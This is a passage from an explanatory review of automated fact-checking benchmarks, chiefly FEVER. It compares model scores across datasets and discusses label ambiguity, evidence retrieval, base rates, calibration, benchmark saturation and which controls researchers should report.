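| Benchmark | Most common label | GPT-5.4 with web search | OpenFC | OpenFC trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 61% | 77.0% | 75.4% | Yes |
| SciFact, two labels | 66% | 79.3% | 89.9% | Yes |
| QuanTemp++ (claims with numbers) | about 58% | 65.2% | 86.9% | Yes |
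| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 34% | 66.9% | 65.6% | No |
| Climate-FEVER | 43% | 45.6% | 47.2% | No |
| HealthFC | 56% | 55.9% | 57.3% | No |

OpenFC has the highest average of all the systems tested, at 70.4%, compared with 65.0% for GPT-5.4. But on the three benchmarks OpenFC hadn't trained on, it scores 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scores 56.1%, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the three it had trained on. Training on a benchmark's claims evidently teaches a system, in part, how that benchmark's annotators use their labels, which doesn't help it on other benchmarks.

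GPT-5.4 with web search did no better on HealthFC than a program that always answers "not enough information". It scored higher without web search, at 61.5%. However, Zerong and colleagues found that some of HealthFC's labels are disputable when annotators relabelled a sample of its claims.

GPT-5.4 may have read published verdicts, because it used its maker's own search tool, and Wang and colleagues describe blocking fact-checking sites only for systems that used the shared tools. Its perfect result on ClaimPlus's supported claims is another reason to suspect this.

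### What counts as "conflicting evidence"?

GPT-5.4's worst results are on the fourth label. Wang and colleagues combined several benchmarks' labels under the name "conflicting evidence" and report an F1 score for each:

| Benchmark | Original label | GPT-5.4 with web search | OpenFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| QuanTemp++ | Conflicting | 15.6 | 75.9 |
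| ClaimPlus | Misleading | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | Disputed | 2.3 | 16.2 |

They define conflicting evidence as credible, relevant evidence on both sides, with no good basis for deciding between them. A misleading claim doesn't always fit this definition, because it can give a true figure that no source disputes but leave out the context. A model that applied the definition to such a claim could answer "supported" or "refuted" and miss that the claim is misleading.

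The published results for ClaimPlus imply that 45 of its 160 claims are misleading, and that GPT-5.4 made about 38 of its 53 errors on them. It was right on about 87% of the other 115 claims.

AVeriTeC has a label that FEVER lacks, "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking". *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, which compares nine models and baselines on four datasets, points out that this label covers two different judgements: that sources contradict each other, and that a claimant has used only the sources that suit the claim. None of the systems scored above 0.22 on this label.

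OpenFC's results also suggest that the label means something different in each benchmark. The last stage of training raised its F1 score for this label from 33.2 to 75.9 on QuanTemp++, but the score barely changed on AVeriTeC and fell from 34.3 to 29.1 on ClaimPlus. If the label required the same skill in each benchmark, some of the improvement on QuanTemp++ should have carried over to the other two.

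GPT-5.4 identified only about one in thirty of the claims that AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting evidence. Some of those claims surely did have credible sources on both sides, so some of the model's misses were real errors.

### How much depends on the evidence?

The cross-benchmark study did not test FEVER because the dataset was too large for its budget. The study's rankings of systems changed from one dataset to the next. SANCTUARY, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, ranked first on scientific claims from SciFact with a macro-F1 of 70.0, but scored only 31.4 on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts. A simple word-based classifier given only the posts scored 59.5.

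A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt and the same claims, and changed only the evidence:

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by a simple word-matching search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Found by searching again when unsure | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

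On AVeriTeC, scores with good and bad evidence differ by 49 points, far too much to be chance even with only 63 claims. The researchers conclude that search limits how well systems do. Their results support this conclusion for systems that rely on retrieved text, but Opus did much better with no evidence than with the retrieved text. The claims are several years old, so the answers may have been in its training data.

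FEVER's annotators judged claims by the evidence alone. If Opus answered "Not Enough Info" when the search returned irrelevant text, it was following the same rule. The paper doesn't report which labels Opus chose, but the 38.1% score may reflect poor search results and adherence to this rule, rather than an inability to check real claims.

### The same models on three benchmarks

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (November 2026) is the most direct test of whether FEVER scores carry over to other claims. Ten open models judged 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. For each claim, every model read the same passages, drawn from the annotators' evidence, so differences in search could not affect the comparison between models.

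| Model | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0% | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 84.0% | 74.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.0% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0% | 73.1% | 48.0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0% | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0% | 79.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.0% | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
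| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0% | 60.2% | 53.0% |
| *Average* | *80.7%* | *71.7%* | *60.1%* |

Nine of the ten models score within five points of each other on FEVER, but the same nine span 17 points on FEVER 2.0 and 24 on AVeriTeC. Gemma and Mistral are tied on FEVER but 16 claims apart on FEVER 2.0, a gap probably too large to be due to chance alone. The model with the lowest FEVER score was also the weakest on FEVER 2.0, but the other models' FEVER scores were of little use in predicting how they would do on real claims.

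The columns are harder to compare with each other than the rows are. Two thirds of the AVeriTeC sample are refuted claims, so always answering "refuted" would score 66%. Only three models did at least that well. AVeriTeC also has the troublesome fourth label. Some models lost points for replying in the wrong format, as DeepSeek-R1 did on 22 of the 293 claims.

The researchers also found that a safeguard that looked harmless on FEVER made results worse on real claims. Their program changed a verdict to NEI if the model's reply didn't properly support it. With Qwen3.5 9B in a full system, these checks raised the number of correct verdicts on FEVER from 80 to 81, but lowered it from 71 to 65 on the real claims in AVeriTeC. Most of the harm came from a rule for claims that report what somebody said. The program applied this rule to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for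 a verb.

Changing the evidence can lower a score as much as changing the benchmark. When the same system had to search all of Wikipedia instead of 46 selected passages, its accuracy on the same FEVER claims fell from 81% to 62%, below its 74% on FEVER 2.0 with selected passages. Nearly all of the drop came from NEI claims, where it went from 24 of 34 correct to 6, while on supported and refuted claims it went from 57 of 66 correct to 56. The small collection often had nothing about the subject of an NEI claim, but the full Wikipedia nearly always had something related, which the model wrongly classified as supporting or refuting the claim.

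## What does a FEVER score say about a model's reliability?

A FEVER score measures how often a system gives the same labels as human annotators to short claims based on Wikipedia. Researchers often use it to support broader conclusions, such as that a system can catch a language model's mistakes or that people can rely on the system's stated confidence. Those conclusions need further assumptions, most of which FEVER doesn't test.

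### What do researchers use FEVER to show?

Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, use FEVER as their main test of accuracy and confidence. Their system searches Wikipedia, has a small language model write 16 candidate answers, picks one with the help of a second model, and estimates the chance that it is right. It labelled 84.71% of claims correctly, ten points more than the same language model without these steps. That is higher than BEVERS's 80.24% on the full task, but the two may not be comparable, because Dixit and Pandey don't give split sizes for FEVER and they trained on VitaminC, which includes some FEVER claims. They also call their result competitive with the 86.4% for Llama 2 70B and 89.2% for GPT-4 reported in other papers, but they don't say which version of the task those figures are for.

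Alege presents the 99.7% result as "real-world validation", evidence that the method carries over from synthetic to real data and that its confidence is trustworthy.

*GSAR* is about grounding, meaning whether a model's statements rest on the evidence it was given. Its intended use is checking reports by teams of AI agents that investigate computer outages, but it tests all five claims about its design on FEVER. It sorts statements into grounded (*G*), ungrounded (*U*), contradicted (*X*) and complementary (*K*), adds up the weights in each group, and computes

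*S* = (*G* + *K*) / (*G* + *U* + *ρX* + *K*)

where *ρ* is a penalty for contradictions. One of the main findings is that setting *ρ* to zero raised the average score with all four language models used as judges. But removing a positive term from the denominator can only raise *S* or leave it unchanged, so no dataset could have shown the opposite. The same is true of moving complementary statements into the ungrounded group, which can only lower *S*. FEVER determined the size of these effects but not their direction.

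*Trust but Verify* promises "auditable, trustworthy AI systems". In its main comparison, the new method raised the best accuracy on FEVER from 42% to 48%. These scores are low for classifiers given gold evidence, and always answering "refuted" would have scored 36%. One classifier had FEVER in its training data but scored only 38% before the new method was added. RoBERTa normally gets close to 89% in this setting, so the low scores are more likely due to a fault such as mismatched labels than to an inability to judge the claims.

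### What does each conclusion assume?

Researchers call a benchmark valid if it measures the ability they are interested in. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and that ability lead to poorly supported scientific claims. With FEVER, there are three such links between the score and reliability:

| Conclusion | What it assumes |
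|---|---|
| The system is good at judging FEVER claims | The labels are right, and the system got them by comparing claims with evidence |
| It can check other statements against sources | Those statements, sources and mistakes are similar enough to FEVER's |
| People can rely on it in use | Its errors are rare and cheap enough, or it gives a warning when it may be wrong |

A high score often fails to establish even the first conclusion, because a model can label many claims correctly without reading the evidence.

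The second is a bigger step. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that FEVER treats claims as standalone texts, whereas research on hallucinations studies the false or unsupported statements that a particular language model produces. People wrote FEVER's false claims by altering true ones. A language model's mistakes may be harder to spot, for instance when it draws a plausible conclusion that its sources don't quite support.

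GSAR includes a small test of this step. Claude Opus 4.7 graded 50 examples based on single FEVER claims, and its grades had a correlation of +0.53 with GSAR's scores. It also graded 50 summaries by a model that had been told to include some overconfident statements, and the correlation there was −0.24, with a 95% range from −0.49 to +0.02. The comparison isn't clean, because Opus saw how GSAR had sorted the statements in the first test and gave nearly all the summaries low grades in the second. But the agreement on FEVER claims didn't carry over to the summaries. GSAR recommends testing on the summaries a system will really produce, "not on atomic benchmark claims".

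Systems with similar FEVER scores can also differ widely on claims from other datasets, so the second conclusion needs its own evidence.

### How many of a verifier's warnings are right?

Even a verifier whose accuracy carries over perfectly can give mostly false alarms. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on both true and false statements, and it checks 1,000 statements of which 20 are false:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
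|---|---|---|---|
| True | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| False | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

It catches 19 of the 20 false statements, but only 19 of its 68 flags are right, or 28%. In general, if a share *π* of statements is false, and the verifier flags a share *r* of the false ones and a share *f* of the true ones, then

share of flags that are right = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| Share of statements that are false | Flags that are right, 95% accuracy | Flags that are right, 99.7% accuracy |
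|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 97% |
| 2% | 28% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 63% |

A balanced test hides this problem. With 500 true and 500 false statements, the same verifier would make 475 correct flags and 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95% in both cases, even though most of its flags are wrong when false statements are rare. FEVER's official test set is a third refuted and a third NEI, so two thirds of its claims lack support. That mix is useful for comparing systems, but it was not meant to estimate how often a language model or a newspaper is wrong.

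The verifier in the example is still useful. Anyone who reviews the 68 statements it flags will find 19 of the 20 errors without reading the other 932. A program that accepted every statement would be more accurate, at 98%, but would find no errors. Deleting all the flagged statements automatically would be a mistake, though, because 49 of them are true.

### Which errors cost more?

Label accuracy counts all errors equally, but in practice accepting an unsupported statement is often worse than questioning a sound one. If a verifier flags a correct drug dose, a pharmacist spends a minute checking it, but if it accepts a wrong dose, a patient may be harmed.

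Consider two verifiers that both score 95% on a balanced test. One catches 99% of false statements and wrongly flags 9% of true ones. The other catches 91% and wrongly flags 1%. On the 1,000 statements above, they would make these errors on average:

| | False statements accepted | True statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious verifier | 0.2 | 88.2 |
| Lenient verifier | 1.8 | 9.8 |

The cautious one accepts 1.6 fewer false statements but raises 78.4 more false alarms. It is the better choice if accepting a false statement is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm (78.4 / 1.6). Otherwise, the lenient one is better. Accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them because it is the same for both.

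False alarms can do harm, though. People who see too many may start ignoring the flags, and a system that removes flagged statements without human review will remove a lot of correct information.

Seo and colleagues note that developers also use verifiers in training, as reward models that score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. If the verifier accepts an unsupported statement, training encourages the model to make similar ones. Wrongly rejecting sound statements is also harmful, since it can teach the model to be vague.

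### Can people rely on its confidence?

A verifier that makes mistakes is easier to use if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into groups *B<sub>b</sub>* by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (|*B<sub>b</sub>*| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B<sub>b</sub>*) − confidence(*B<sub>b</sub>*)|

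Here *N* is the total number of answers. Zero is a perfect score, but a low ECE doesn't mean that a system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Alege's FEVER results show why:

| System | Label accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LPF-SPN | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| LPF-Learned | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Evidential deep learning, individual evidence | 50.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 82.3% |

The system with the lowest ECE gave practically every claim the same label. It was right about half the time and roughly 50% confident, so it was almost perfectly calibrated but useless for checking claims.

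A system with 99.7% accuracy that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.3%, the same as LPF-Learned's and lower than LPF-SPN's. With so few errors, ECE on FEVER can't show whether either version is less confident in answers that are more likely to be wrong.

Overconfidence cannot be the main cause of the language models' high ECE, contrary to Alege's explanation. Qwen was right on 62% of claims, so its ECE would have been at most 38% even if it had been certain of every answer. The rest of the reported ECE must come from low confidence in correct answers or from a mistake in how the experiment recorded confidence.

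Dixit and Pandey's evidence is better because they also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. At 84.71% accuracy, a system that was always 84.71% confident would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.130. Their system scores 0.083, so its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

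But when they examined 250 of the system's errors, the most overconfident were those caused by a failed search, which had often returned a page about the wrong person or thing. Text about a namesake can appear to settle a claim, so nothing in the evidence indicates that the answer may be wrong. These confident mistakes are not visible in the ECE of 1.25%, which covers the whole test.

Calibration also depends on how common false statements are. If a verifier assigns 95% confidence to its flags and is well calibrated on a balanced test, the odds that a flag is right are 19 to 1. When only 20 statements in 1,000 are false, those odds are multiplied by 20/980, which gives 19 to 49, or the same 28% as before, though the verifier would still assign 95% confidence.

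Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading language models how confident they were in their answers. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser.

### Is an old benchmark still worth using?

FEVER's problems are part of a wider debate about saturated benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Withholding the test data made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks withheld it. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for the same fixed test until the best systems get similar scores, but they acknowledge that their data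 can't establish the cause.

Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = exp(−((*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>) / SE)²)

SE is the standard error, calculated as if a test with *n* items had only √*n*, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. When ten open models judged 100 FEVER claims, the best scored 85% and the fifth-best 81%. That gives an index of 0.94, or "very high" saturation, even though the best model got 15 claims wrong. With the same scores on all 19,998 competition claims, the index would be 0.45, or "moderate". The ordinary standard error for that many claims would be under 0.4 points, making a four-point gap unmistakable.

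When Akhtar and colleagues changed the index's settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but fewer than half remained in the same category. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore fairly uncertain.

Saturation of a valid benchmark means that systems have mastered the task. It is a problem, though, when systems look equal but differ in robustness or calibration. This has happened on FEVER, where adding VitaminC to a classifier's training data made the classifier much better at adjusting its verdicts when the evidence changed but barely changed its FEVER score.

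FEVER is still useful in at least three ways:

- **As a regression test.** Developers can rerun it cheaply after changing their software to check that nothing has broken. A low score is more informative here than a high one. The 38% from a classifier trained on FEVER is exactly the kind of result that should send a developer looking for a fault.
- **As training data.** GSAR compares itself with HHEM-2.1-Open, a hallucination detector trained partly on FEVER, which caught every refuted claim in a sample of 200. That result shows that the detector learned the task, but it is weak evidence of how the detector would do on other material.
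- **As a search test.** Finding the right page among millions is still a realistic problem, and failed searches were the largest group among the 250 errors that Dixit and Pandey examined. FEVER's claims usually name their subject, so a good result is more of a minimum requirement than proof that a search program can handle harder claims.

None of these uses depends on FEVER measuring reliability in general.

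### What should researchers report with a score?

A few inexpensive controls would make a FEVER score much more informative:

- **The setting.** Researchers should name the claims they used, the number of labels and the source of the evidence, including the text supplied for NEI claims. Without this, readers can't tell whether 85% is an excellent result or a poor one.
- **A claim-only baseline.** This should use the same model and the same claims as the main result.
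- **Swapped evidence.** The symmetric test set is a model for this. The most useful figure is the share of claims that the system labels correctly with both pieces of evidence.
- **Results by label.** Readers need the share of refuted claims that the system catches and the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. They can then work out how many flags would be right at their own rate of false statements. NEI results should be separate for each kind of evidence.
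- **An interval.** A score of 95% has a margin of error of about four points with 100 claims, one point with 1,800 and 0.3 points with 19,998. The margin is wider for a single label, which covers only some of the claims. If a verifier misses none of 300 refuted claims, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

GSAR shows how much the last control matters. In a test on 50 claims, GPT-5.4 identified 31% of the refuted claims as contradicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each identified 15%, consistent with four and two claims out of 13. Opus 4.7 identified 6% in a separate run on 200 claims, and GSAR recommended GPT models for catching contradictions. On 1,000 claims, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of the four models, at 31%, and Opus had the highest, at 37%.
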